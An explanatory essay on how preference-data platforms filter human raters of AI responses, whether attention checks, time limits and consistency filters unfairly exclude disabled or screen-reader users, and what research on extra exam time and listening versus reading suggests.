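Cox's interviews with contractors showed that some raters don't try, and some people run more than one account. Fake accounts could do more damage than careless raters because they can all vote the same way. Suppose 100 genuine raters prefer A by 60 to 40, and one person uses a program to run 30 accounts that always choose B. B now wins by 70 to 60. Collecting more genuine votes would help, but it would be easier to notice that 30 accounts answer every task in two seconds.

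Even researchers who study barriers use filters. Rechkemmer and Yin dropped 103 of their 1,200 survey responses as potentially unreliable, for reasons such as the respondent submitting the survey twice or finishing it in under a minute, when the average was just over four minutes. In a smaller follow-up survey, they read the 34 responses and removed three that looked like spam.

Filters can remove a large share of preference data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited people through the online platform Prolific and asked them to compare AI responses to their own past questions. It collected 972 judgments and removed 151, almost 16%, because the pair of responses was incomplete, the participant had failed an attention check, or the participant's behaviour looked abnormal in some other way. The paper doesn't report how many judgments it removed for each reason. Behaviour that looked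 abnormal could have come from a bot or from a person who works in an unusual way.

An attention check is a question with an obvious answer, such as a text with an instruction in the middle to choose B. It catches raters who don't read. But if raters have to click a red button or read an instruction in an image, the check also catches people who can't see the color or the image, and the record of a failed check looks the same in both cases.

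Requiring a minimum time on a task removes bots and careless people but also some experts and fast readers, while setting a maximum time removes people who have left the computer but also those who use slow equipment or need a rest. Some respondents to Rechkemmer and Yin's follow-up survey took almost an hour on a task the researchers had expected to take 20 minutes, and later explained that they had stopped to rest or stretch.

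### Dropping raters who contradict themselves

A third kind of filter checks for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues make the strongest case for paying attention to it, because they think many ratings don't express a preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The idea goes back to Converse, who reported in 1964 that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey respondents may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and raters may have to answer because the form gives them no other option.

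The clearest example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI responses. A user types "Hello" and the model replies with a greeting and an offer of help. One rater scored this same exchange at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases in which one person had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by the probable cause:

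| Probable cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater had no real preference | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the rater formed an opinion on the spot, and it depended on what stood out at the time | 14 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misread or misunderstood the task | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 |

These proportions apply only to the 44 contradictions. The researchers had to infer the causes from the material and the scores, without seeing how raters entered them. If raters used a slider, someone with a tremor or someone whose screen reader announced the wrong value could produce the same jump from 10 to 100 as someone with no opinion. Nothing suggests that this happened in PRISM, but a filter built on the same evidence would treat all three as unreliable.

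The finding that filtering changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts comes from a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which about 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI model were. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same rater's scores

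If a rater's scores have a variance of 400 on privacy prompts and 800 on random sets of the same size, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then split the raters at the median, so the "inconsistent" raters are the half with higher ratios, not a few extreme cases. The more consistent half rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average.

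To see how this could change a verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They add up to 28, which would be roughly 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the figure was calculated that way, dropping the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

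Either figure is large enough to matter, but neither is evidence that the consistent raters were right. A filter based on this ratio could also remove people for distinguishing mild requests from dangerous ones. Requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a rater who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 will look less consistent than a rater who gives both 70. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

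Their other tests avoid this problem by comparing requests with the same meaning. Of 281 such comparisons, 16.7% produced scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But these comparisons came from only three pairs of requests.

### Whether disability explains the inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict which raters would be inconsistent, using data on 97 people from PluriHarms. The traits were race, sex, LGBTQ identity, age, education, income, politics, the importance of religion, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological factors that the results don't break down. None was a strong predictor. The list doesn't include disability or the use of a screen reader or other assistive technology. The researchers report a similar result for PRISM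 but don't list the traits they used there.

The finding that traits explained little therefore doesn't show whether disabled raters are more likely to fail a consistency filter. A group of 97 people might include only one or two screen-reader users, or none, so the researchers could hardly have estimated the effect even if they had asked about disability.

The results give a reason for caution in removing raters. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation that the traits did not explain, while differences between people accounted for only about 11%. An employer that finds many contradictions on one kind of prompt may therefore do better to rewrite the question or add an "unsure" option than to dismiss the raters.

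Ghafouri and colleagues think rater carelessness is at most part of the explanation, because the contradictions persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. Passing a check therefore doesn't guarantee a stable opinion. Even a perfectly consistent rater can measure the wrong thing, for example by taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

### Why one study kept its fastest rater

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* used seven raters, the fastest of whom took a median of 108 seconds per pair of stories. A minimum time based on the other raters might have excluded this person. The study kept the ratings because the rater was an English major and professional reader, worked at a steady pace throughout, and had little influence on the results, which changed by less than two percentage points when this person's votes were removed.

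The first two reasons are good, but the third is weaker, because a rater who voted at random would also have had little influence. The seven raters together gave 55.2% of their votes to one group of AI models. If one of them had voted at random, the other six would have averaged about 56%, so removing the random votes would have changed the result by less than one point.

A better test of carelessness is whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. Each rater in this study gave an overall preference and judged five qualities of the stories, such as empathy and engagement. For six of the seven raters, the overall preference agreed fairly well with at least one of the other judgments, which random clicking would not produce.

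These researchers could consider a rater's background because they had chosen seven people from 70 applicants. A platform with thousands of anonymous accounts may have little more than the recorded times. But it could still check whether a rater works at a steady pace and gives consistent answers, which could justify keeping a very slow rater as well as a very fast one.

### Telling carelessness from a barrier

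A platform can do much better than dismissing raters who fail a single attention check. Suppose a platform has 1,000 raters, of whom 40 are careless and 20 use screen readers, and its check is an image without a text description. The check is failed by 80% of the careless raters, all the screen-reader users, and 2% of everyone else. That is about 71 people, of whom only 32 are careless. If the platform dismissed them all, it would lose every screen-reader user, and most of the people it dismissed would have done nothing wrong.

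Now suppose the platform gives a second check, in plain text and without a timer, to everyone who fails the first, and dismisses only those who fail both. If the failure rates are otherwise the same, and screen-reader users now do as well as other attentive people, it dismisses about 26 raters, nearly all of them careless. However, about 14 careless raters remain instead of eight. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm the additional six do, and on what the platform loses when a whole group of people disappears from its data.

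Repeated tasks can also help distinguish raters hindered by the task from careless ones. If a rater contradicts an earlier vote under a time limit but not with plenty of time, the time limit is the more likely cause. If the contradictions stop when the employer fixes the form, the form was the cause. A careless rater has less reason to improve after either change, though one who knows the employer is watching might.

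Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's tasks, with at least 20 other tasks before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats before judging a rater. They estimate that this would cost about $250 on a project with a $5,000 budget. Even then, a strict cut-off would exclude many ordinary people. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, they chose the same response only 68% of the time. A rater with that underlying rate who had to match at least 60% of their earlier votes on 15 repeated tasks would have a 17% chance of failing through bad luck alone.

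Participants were also less consistent when their preference was mild. Those who had called one response "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for those who had called it "slightly better". An employer should therefore expect more contradictions on close pairs, and could use pairs with a clear difference in quality to test whether someone is paying attention.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that someone review flagged raters before excluding them, and that employers treat unusually fast ratings as a reason to look more closely. A reviewer could check whether the rater tends to choose one side of the screen, whether written reasons match the votes, and whether the problem began with a change to the form. This takes time, but only raters flagged by the automatic check need to be reviewed.

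It would also help to let raters report a barrier before it damages their record. A button could let them return a task with the reason "I can't operate this form" or "I need more time", which could provide most of the useful information without requiring them to name a disability. Zyskowski and colleagues proposed a similar process in 2015 for workers to contest the effect on their reputation when a disability has forced them to abandon a task. Dishonest raters could misuse the button, but an employer could check a complaint by testing the form with a keyboard and a screen reader.

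Pay also affects the evidence, since a person who loses money by working slowly may rush and then look careless. In their follow-up survey, Rechkemmer and Yin paid $5 for the first 20 minutes and $1.25 for every further five minutes, so slow respondents still earned $15 an hour. They told people this in advance to encourage detailed answers, and the average respondent spent about 26 minutes. An employer who paid raters this way could see which of them still rushed when working slowly no longer lost them money.

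## What research on extra time in tests shows

Paying slow raters for extra minutes improves the data only if they rate better with more time. In England, exam boards approved 25% extra time for between 16.6% and 25.5% of exam students in 2024/25, according to Tes' *At least one in six students given extra time in exams* (2025). Researchers have studied the effects of extra time for decades, mostly in US schools and universities. Their results suggest which effects to look for in raters, but not how large those effects would be.

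### Removing a barrier or changing the test

An accommodation changes how a person takes a test without changing what the test measures. The US professional standards for testing call a change that makes scores no longer comparable a "modification". Lovett, in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, distinguishes target skills, which the examiner wants to measure, from access skills, which a person needs to take part, such as seeing the page or filling in small circles with a pencil. An accommodation should make up for a weak access skill, never for a weak target skill. A calculator could therefore be an accommodation in a physics exam but not in an exam on mental arithmetic.

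In a preference comparison, larger text is an accommodation. AI summaries of two long responses would save a slow reader time, but they would be a modification, because the rater would be judging the summaries instead of the responses. Extra time is an accommodation if the employer wants considered opinions, but a modification if it wants first impressions.

Lovett also describes comfort measures, which make a test less unpleasant for people who could take it anyway, and counts some accommodations for test anxiety among them.

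### The interaction hypothesis

Extra time might remove a barrier, or it might just make a test easier. The interaction hypothesis offers a way to tell: a valid accommodation helps people with the relevant disability and does not help others. A weaker version, called differential boost, lets everyone gain as long as disabled people gain more. These invented average scores illustrate both:

| Group | Standard time | Extra time, interaction hypothesis | Extra time, weaker version |
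|---|---|---|---|
| With a relevant disability | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Without one | 75 | 75 | 80 |

If the interaction hypothesis is right, people without a disability already have enough time, so examiners can give extra time only to disabled candidates and a score of 75 will still mean the same for everyone.

Under the weaker version, the standard limit lowers everyone's scores. If the test is not meant to measure speed, the real gap between the groups is five points, 80 against 75. The gap is 15 points when everyone has standard time and zero when only disabled candidates get extra time. The second arrangement is off by five points rather than ten, but only extra time for everyone gives the right gap. Sireci (2008), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, likewise concludes that everyone should have more time if it helps everyone and the test is not meant to measure speed.

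### Who gains from extra time

The evidence fits the weaker version better. In a 2003 review, Sireci, Li and Scarpati found that extra time generally raised scores for students with and without disabilities, but more for those with disabilities. They suspected that the time limits on many of the tests were too tight for everybody.

Some of the studies behind this conclusion are weak. In 1991 Runyan gave a reading test to 16 university students with learning disabilities (in North America, this means specific difficulties such as dyslexia) and 15 without. Only the students with learning disabilities improved significantly when they could work past the 20-minute limit. But as Zuriff later pointed out, anyone who had finished within 20 minutes could not improve.

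Reviewers disagree on how to classify some results. In a study of sixth-graders by Huesman and Frisbie, extra time raised the reading scores of pupils with learning disabilities by the equivalent of 0.61 of a school year. Pupils without disabilities gained 0.38 of a school year in one district and 0.09 in another. Sireci counts the study as support for the interaction hypothesis, with reservations. Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025), in *Extra time in assessments*, list it among the studies in which both groups improved at a similar rate.

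Cuff and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of extra time for Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Most found that extra time had some benefit, and disabled students often gained more than others. In a few studies nobody gained, probably because the standard time was already generous. In some, students without disabilities gained more. This may be because researchers had set such tight limits that even the extended time was too short for everyone, or because some students did not know the material, which extra time cannot fix.

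The National Center on Educational Outcomes, a US research centre, is more doubtful and calls the research inconclusive. Its 2026 fact sheet, *Extended Time*, covers 26 studies, of which 11 found a benefit, 12 found no significant effect and three had mixed results. The fact sheet includes dissertations, which Cuff and colleagues left out. A simple count also doesn't distinguish small studies that missed an effect from studies that showed there was none.

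The studies closest to a workplace come from the Canadian military. *Determining the Appropriateness of Extended Time Accommodations in Standardized Cognitive Ability Testing* (Furlano, Goodrich and colleagues, 2021) gave 122 trainees a practice version of the aptitude test that recruits take. Of these trainees, 24 reported a learning disability or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Everyone wrote in blue until the normal time ran out, then in red for another 50% of that time. The average score rose from 38.4 to 39.4 out of 60. In a computerised repeat with 234 university students, 27 of whom reported one of these conditions, the average rose from 34.9 to 37.7, and even an eighth more time raised scores.

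Neither study found that the gain depended on having a learning disability or ADHD, so Furlano and colleagues concluded that extra time was not an appropriate accommodation on this test. But groups of 24 and 27 are too small to rule out a moderately larger gain for students with these conditions. The pen method also made it hard for anyone's score to fall, since the red answers were mostly additions to the blue ones.

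Before these experiments, the researchers had checked the records of 12,555 applicants and decided that speed was not a factor in the test. They relied partly on Stafford's quotient, which was 0.23 or lower for every question, below their cut-off of 0.30. In the experiments, however, extra time helped both groups, almost entirely on the problem-solving questions. An employer who found few expired tasks in a rating project could likewise wrongly conclude that the time limit had no effect.

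### How much extra time people need

Harrison, Pollock and Holmes (2022), in *Provision of Extended Assessment Time in Post-secondary Settings*, make the best-known recent case for giving less extra time. They conclude that research supports at most 25% more time for most university and college students with learning disabilities, and only on tasks that the disability affects. They found no support for extra time for students with ADHD or mental health conditions, and no research that settles whether autistic students should get it.

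The 25% figure rests partly on a 2013 experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues with a difficult reading test. With 25% more time, students with learning disabilities reached as many questions as other students did in the standard time. With 50% more time, they reached more questions than the other students had. The extra time needed also varied by task. In a study of the SAT, a US university admissions test, students with learning disabilities used about 4% more time on writing, 14% more on mathematics and 25% more on critical reading.

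These figures are averages, so a limit based on them would be too short for some students. Harrison and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of university tests in which students with learning disabilities were allowed 50% extra time. The students finished about two-thirds of the tests with no more than 25% extra, but used more than 50% extra on 17% of them. Harrison and colleagues suggest that some of these students may have had severe difficulties, while others may never have learned to work quickly. They would allow 50% extra in exceptional cases with objective evidence. Cuff and colleagues found no empirical basis for England's usual allowance of 25%.

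The conclusion about ADHD also seems too firm, since NCEO lists three studies of school students with ADHD that found a benefit from extra time and three that found none. Harrison and colleagues suggest breaks that stop the clock instead, because some students with ADHD say they want extra time to move around or regain focus. Digital Promise's *Rethinking Testing Accommodations to Effectively Support Learners* (2025) describes a study in which students with extra time alone did better in mathematics than students with breaks alone or with both. Schools may have given breaks to students who were already struggling more, so this result does not show that breaks do harm.

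Few of these studies involve people who are blind or have limited use of their hands, and Cuff and colleagues call for more research on physical disabilities. A rule that gives dyslexic students 25% extra time therefore doesn't show how long a rater using a screen reader needs.

### Who uses the extra time

*Research Question 2*, from Project ETUDE at Columbia University's Teachers College, uses computer logs from a US national mathematics test that fourth- and eighth-graders took in 2017. It reports that students who had the computer read text aloud, enlarged the text or used a digital scratchpad spent substantially longer on each question, even after the researchers allowed for the type of disability and the difficulty of the question. The tools may not account for all of the extra time, since students may have turned to them when they were already stuck. Still, the researchers recommend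 allowing more time whenever a test includes such tools.

Most students with extra time did not use it. Among eighth-graders who had it, about 28% used any, according to Teachers College, Columbia University's *Research Question 1*. Most students who visited or revisited questions during the extra time would have got the same score if the test had stopped at the standard limit.

The test had no consequences for the students, and those who thought it unimportant were less likely to stay on, so unused time does not show that the extra time was useless. Teachers College, Columbia University's *Takeaways* advises schools to consider low effort as a reason for unused time. Extra time may also calm people who never use it, a benefit the researchers could not detect by comparing a student's score before and after the standard limit.

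Ogut, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Universal by Design*, found a more favourable result in data from the same eighth-grade test. Disabled students who used extra time did about 3.5 to 4 percentage points better per question than those who had it but did not use it. But the average scores suggest that these groups differed in much more than time. Students who used extra time averaged 6.57 out of 25, those who had it but did not use it averaged 5.22, and disabled students who were never offered it averaged 5.84. Merely being offered extra time is very unlikely to have lowered anyone's score. More probably, persistent students stayed on and discouraged ones left. Ogut and colleagues adjusted for background and school, but these adjustments may not capture persistence.

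### The dispute over fairness

Critics of extra time argue that it can make a score less informative. Harrison and colleagues cite a study of the US law school admission test in which students who had extra time earned first-year grades almost half a standard deviation lower than other students with the same scores. If grades follow a bell curve, the average student who had extra time would outrank only about a third of the others. Medical students who had taken their admission test with extra time also took longer to graduate and failed more often than other students with equivalent scores.

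They also argue that extra time rewards people who know how to get it. Students can fake slow reading, and in the US college admissions scandal some were coached to feign learning problems. Lovett cites a 2019 New York Times analysis which found that about 5.8% of pupils in the richest 1% of US schools had a plan entitling them to accommodations, compared with 1.5% in the poorest 1%.

Neither argument is decisive. The lower grades may mean that extra time inflated the admission scores, but law and medical students with disabilities may face barriers that longer exams do not remove, such as heavy reading loads. The gap between rich and poor schools could reflect false claims in the rich ones, unmet needs in the poor ones, or both.

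Sireci suggests giving extra time to a representative sample of ordinary candidates, measuring how much they gain, and adjusting the scores of everyone who takes the longer version. In the invented example, ordinary candidates gained five points. Subtracting five from the disabled candidates' 75 gives 70, which restores the correct five-point gap.

A simpler solution is to remove tight limits for everyone. Cuff and colleagues point out that a disabled candidate who receives too much extra time gains no real advantage if other candidates can already do their best in the standard time. Lovett gives generous time limits as an example of universal design, which means designing a test from the start to be usable by as many people as possible. Some people would still need individual arrangements, and the approach does not suit tests where speed is part of what is being measured. Ofqual found only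 limited evidence of time pressure in England's main school exams, but it wants the designers of future exams to consider explicitly whether the standard time is enough, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual calls for exam time scrutiny as revised access arrangements published*.

This reply is even stronger for rating work. Selective exams have a limited number of places, so one candidate's unfair gain can be another's loss. An employer that wants considered votes loses nothing if every rater becomes more accurate, and if everyone gets a generous time limit, nobody has to prove a disability. Sireci's adjustment would not help with rating, because a vote for response A has no score to subtract five points from.

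### What counts as improvement for a rater

Exam researchers can count additional correct answers, but an employer collecting preference comparisons needs another sign that extra time has helped.

The easiest outcome to measure is completion, the share of tasks that a rater finishes within the limit. It shows which raters the limit excludes, but it also counts last-second guesses as completed tasks.

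Another measure is repeat consistency, or how often a rater gives the same vote on the same pair under the same time limit. Guessing lowers it. But a rater who always picks the longer response will score well, so a short limit could raise consistency by pushing people toward a simple rule.

Agreement with the rater's own untimed judgment is more informative. The rater votes under a time limit, then judges the same pair days later without one. If the limit made the rater judge by length, the two votes will often differ. The untimed vote may be wrong, and Cuff and colleagues mention a few studies in which extra time did some harm, possibly because people reconsidered correct answers and changed them. But if the employer wants considered opinions, comparing the two votes is the most direct way to check whether the limit changes the rater's judgment.

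Two untimed votes do not always match. In a small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response only 68% of the time. An employer therefore has to compare agreement under a short time limit with agreement under a long one, rather than with perfect agreement.

### An experiment on raters

The experiment needs raters with one specific barrier, such as reliance on a screen reader, and raters without it. Mixing screen-reader users with dyslexic raters could hide an effect that only one group has. Researchers should recruit some participants who are not on rating platforms, since the people most affected by time limits may already have left. Before the experiment, they should fix problems in the form, such as unlabelled buttons, so that extra time does not merely make up for them.

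Within each group, a random half would judge 30 pairs with a limit of three minutes per pair, and the other half would judge the same pairs with a limit of 30 minutes per pair. The longer limit matches the factor of ten in the web accessibility standard and should avoid an extension that is still too short. When time runs out, a message would ask the rater to vote at once, and the software would mark the vote as late. The researchers could then analyse the results with and without late votes, instead of losing the votes of the slowest raters.

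A week later, everyone would judge the same pairs again without a time limit. The two responses in each pair would swap sides, so that a habit of clicking on the left would not look like a stable opinion. Everyone would earn an hourly wage throughout.

The table shows some possible results, with invented figures for how often the first vote matches the untimed one. Each cell gives the figure for the short limit, then the figure for the long limit.

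| Raters with the barrier | Other raters | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% | 70%, 70% | The short limit distorts only the votes of raters with the barrier, so extra time for them is enough |
| 55%, 70% | 65%, 70% | The short limit is too tight for everyone and worse for raters with the barrier, so everyone should have longer |
| 60%, 70% | 60%, 70% | The short limit is equally harmful to both groups, so everyone should have longer |
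| 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | The short limit does not noticeably change votes |
| 60%, 60% | 70%, 70% | Time is not the problem; the form may be, or this group may have less settled opinions on these pairs |

A fall from 70% to 60% is as large as the one that would occur if half of the raters' votes were replaced with coin tosses, since coin tosses would match the later votes half the time.

Completion rates could change the conclusion. If agreement is 70% in every condition, but raters with the barrier finish only half of their tasks within three minutes while others finish nearly all, the limit is excluding people without distorting their judgment. An employer who discarded late votes would then lose half of that group's data. The researchers should also check which responses gain votes under the short limit. If longer responses do, hurrying adds bias as well as noise.

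The experiment would need far more raters with the barrier than the 24 and 27 people who reported a learning disability or ADHD in the Canadian studies. If raters' underlying rates of agreement have a standard deviation of ten points, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the two groups' gains would require about 55 raters under each limit in each group, or 220 in all, 110 of them with the barrier. At seven minutes per judgment, roughly the average that CH-Wang and colleagues recorded for difficult pairs, judging 30 pairs twice would take each rater seven hours. At $15 an hour, wages would total about $23,000, and more if screen-reader users took longer. A company with thousands of contractors could easily afford this, but it would be a serious expense for many academic researchers.

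### Who pays for the extra minutes

Universities that give extra time have to pay for invigilators and separate rooms. Harrison and colleagues consider this expensive, given that students rarely use all of the extra time. Online rating doesn't need invigilators or separate rooms, and a longer limit costs nothing when a rater finishes early.

Suppose 90 raters take three minutes per comparison and ten take six, all at $15 an hour. Each vote costs $0.75 from the first group and $1.50 from the second, or about $0.83 on average. Keeping the slower raters therefore raises the average cost per vote by 10% and adds some delay while slow tasks remain open.

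If the employer paid a flat $0.75 per task, it would avoid this cost, but the slower raters' hourly pay would be halved, so many of them would probably rush. Few people would then use the longer limit, and the employer might conclude that nobody needed it.

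## Whether judging by ear gives the same judgments as reading

A longer time limit may let a screen-reader user finish a comparison, but hearing the responses instead of reading them could still change the vote. Exam researchers have a similar problem when a teacher or computer reads a test aloud to a pupil who struggles with print.

### When reading aloud changes a test

Hearing a mathematics exam instead of reading it should not change what the exam measures, because the words are only a way to present the problem. But in a reading exam, Sireci explains, reading the passage aloud may turn a test of reading comprehension into a test of listening comprehension. The scores are then comparable only if the same people are good at both.

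Whether a reading test still works when read aloud depends on what the examiner means by reading. If it tests decoding, the skill of turning letters into words, reading it aloud makes it pointless because someone else does the decoding. It may still work if it tests whether pupils can follow an argument.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) found that having a test read aloud raised reading scores for pupils with and without disabilities, but more for those with disabilities. According to a summary of the paper, disabled pupils gained an average of 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests but only 0.13 on mathematics tests. As with extra time, these gains alone don't show whether reading the test aloud removed a barrier or made the test easier.

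Some researchers have checked more directly whether the test still measures the same thing. Tippets and Michaels, whom Sireci cites, looked at which questions pupils tended to get right together and found the same pattern whether or not someone had read the test aloud. Education Week's *NAEP Provides Vehicle for Study of Read-Aloud Option* (2014) describes a study of about 2,000 California pupils that reached a similar conclusion about a national reading test. Fourth-graders with learning disabilities who heard the whole test scored 5.8 points higher, out of a possible 33, than those without accommodation. The differences among eighth-graders were smaller and more mixed. Sireci, reviewing earlier and smaller studies, saw little support for reading aloud on reading tests.

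Most preference comparisons are not meant to measure how well the rater reads, so a rater should be able to judge the responses by ear, much as a pupil can listen to a mathematics problem instead of reading it. The exceptions are tasks where appearance matters, such as judging whether a table is easy to scan.

### The same words as text and as speech

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether people judge AI responses differently when they hear them than when they read them. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and converted the responses to synthetic speech. They recruited 106 people online and randomly assigned half to read and half to listen. They excluded 12 who preferred a nonsensical response in an attention check, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners.

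Each person judged 20 pairs, scoring both responses on a slider from 1 to 100 and then choosing one or declaring a tie. About nine people in each group scored each response. Both groups received the two responses one after the other and read the earlier conversation as text. Listeners had to play each response to the end before they could replay it.

| Measure | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
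| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Difficulty, as rated by participants (1 to 5) | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Reliability of one person's scores | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the group's average scores | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Average gap between the two scores when a person chose a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |

The reliability measure, called the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses, as opposed to differences between raters or random error. It would be 1 if everyone gave each response the same score. Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one person's scores have reliability R, the average of n people has:

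reliability of the average = n × R / (1 + (n − 1) × R)

With R = 0.31 and about nine listeners, this gives a reliability of roughly 0.8. The differences in reliability between readers and listeners were small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that listening made the scores less reliable.

Longer responses got higher scores in both groups, but length raised readers' scores about 40% more than listeners'. Listeners can't see at a glance which response is longer, and every extra sentence takes them more time to hear. The evidence for the difference between the groups is weak, only just reaching statistical significance (p = 0.045). In a follow-up on 30 prompts, 45 listeners also heard the earlier conversation, and length then had little detectable effect on their scores.

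Listeners also chose winners based on smaller gaps. This fits research with more than 4,000 participants that Munz describes in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*. In that research, listeners found it harder than readers to use information that makes sense only by comparison, such as a dictionary having 20,000 entries, and so gave less extreme ratings.

Listeners' smaller score gaps could reduce their influence in a mixed group. If an employer averaged everyone's scores, a typical listener's preference would move the result about two-thirds as far as a reader's. If the employer treated any gap under 30 points as a tie, it would discard more than half of the listeners' preferences but fewer than half of the readers'. Counting only which option each person preferred would avoid both problems.

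### Whether the winners really changed

Broukhim and colleagues averaged readers' scores and listeners' scores separately. The two groups favoured the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, about as often as expected by chance.

Much of the disagreement on nearly half of the judgments could be noise rather than an effect of format. The reliability figures describe scores for single responses, while the winner depends on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Raters might reliably give both answers to one prompt about 85 and both answers to another about 50, yet have no consistent view of which answer in each pair is better.

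On 30 of the prompts, the researchers repeatedly split each group in half at random and compared the winners the two halves picked. The halves agreed only 54% of the time on average among readers and 56% among listeners. Full groups are twice as large, so their results should be less noisy. If format made no difference and the errors followed a bell curve, full groups with this much noise would agree on roughly 59% of winners. With only 100 prompts, the 53% agreement between readers and listeners is not clearly lower than that. But raters agreed less on these 30 prompts than on the full set, so the right benchmark may be higher than 59%.

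Agreement rose steadily as Broukhim and colleagues limited the comparison to pairs with a more decisive winner in both groups. It was substantially higher among the pairs with the strongest preferences, though fewer pairs qualified. Noise would produce this pattern because it mostly reverses close pairs, but a small effect of format would also reverse close pairs first.

The size of the gaps is better evidence of a real change. Format shifted the gap between the two responses by different amounts on different prompts, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, and this variation was too large to be chance (p < 0.001). The gap did not shift in one direction overall. Format therefore seems to change some judgments, but probably far fewer than 47 in 100.

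Listening and reading produced different winners on 68% of the 40 prompts that make sense only in light of the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the other 60. Listeners had to read the conversation and then hear the response, so the switch between formats may have contributed to the difference.

### Why listeners might miss mistakes

Listening may differ from reading in more than the fact that speech disappears as soon as it is spoken. In *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, Geipel and Keysar ran five experiments with 1,243 people. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people say that a runner who passes the person in second place is now first, but the runner is now second. In one experiment, people who read such puzzles normally solved 54% of them. Those who read them one phrase at a time, without being able to go back,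 solved 47%, and those who heard them solved 37%. The three groups did equally well on ordinary problems.

A listener might be more likely than a reader to accept a plausible mistake in an AI response. Speech may also create its own time pressure. *The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (2023) attributes part of the influence of spoken recommendations to a sense of urgency that arises because the words do not last.

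Listeners were almost as accurate as readers in *Hear Me Out* (Roy, Maxwell and colleagues, 2023), which asked 49 crowdworkers to judge whether passages answered a search query and compared their judgments with those of professional assessors. Readers agreed with the assessors 68% of the time and listeners 66%, but listeners took 30 seconds per passage and readers 18. Listeners were less frustrated and rated their own performance higher.

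However, the passages were short. On the longest ones, of 121 to 151 words, readers' majority votes were right for 22 of 24 passages and listeners' for 19 of 24. That difference could easily be chance, but pairs of AI responses are often longer than these passages. Each crowdworker also judged one passage at a time, and *Not-so Easy Listening*, a paper reporting fifteen experiments on voice shopping, suggests that hearing information impairs comparisons more than separate judgments. Listening may therefore do little harm when a rater checks one brief answer, but more when the rater compares two long ones from memory.

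### A 90-second limit for readers and listeners

Suppose an employer times some readers, who average 79 seconds per pair of responses, and sets a limit of 90 seconds. The average reader has 11 seconds to spare. A listener who needs the average 136 seconds runs out of time 46 seconds before finishing, perhaps having heard all of the first response but only part of the second.

If people's average times in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues follow a bell curve, about 61% of readers but 10% of listeners would typically finish a pair within 90 seconds. Listeners would need about 155 seconds to have the same proportional allowance as readers. These figures probably overstate the time needed for the judgment alone, because nobody was in a hurry and listeners also had to set a slider for sound quality.

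These results also don't transfer directly to screen-reader users. Broukhim and colleagues did not select people for their experience with screen readers, and their listeners could not skip or scrub through the first playback. The voice spoke about 158 words a minute, while the average participant in *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) could follow about 298. That study of 1,409 volunteers found that visually impaired people generally had higher listening rates than sighted people, but the advantage appeared only in a statistical model that predicted each person's rate. The raw averages were almost equal.

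At 298 words a minute, the same recordings would take 53% as long to play. If playback took 90 of the 136 seconds (the 90 is an invented figure), a fast listener would need about 94 seconds in total and would still narrowly miss the limit. A speed that someone can follow in a listening test may also be too fast for comparing two long responses.

Experience with a screen reader could affect raters' judgments as well as how long they take. Someone who has used one for years may be better at remembering and comparing spoken text than a sighted person doing it for the first time. An employer who wants to know how experienced users judge should test them with their own software and usual speed settings.

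### Larger text, translation and phones

Exams provide some evidence on other formats. In one study that Sireci reviews, large print raised reading scores for pupils with and without learning disabilities. In another, marking answers in the test booklet instead of on a separate sheet made no difference. Pupils with limited English did not gain from bilingual booklets that translated everything except the reading passages. A simplified English dictionary did not help them in general, though it helped some of those with lower proficiency.

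Larger text takes up more of a rater's screen, so two responses that other raters see side by side may appear one after the other, as they can on a phone. Order then matters, because both readers and listeners in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues gave slightly higher scores to the second response. An employer who randomises the order can't remove this effect from individual raters' scores, but can stop it from favouring one response across many raters.

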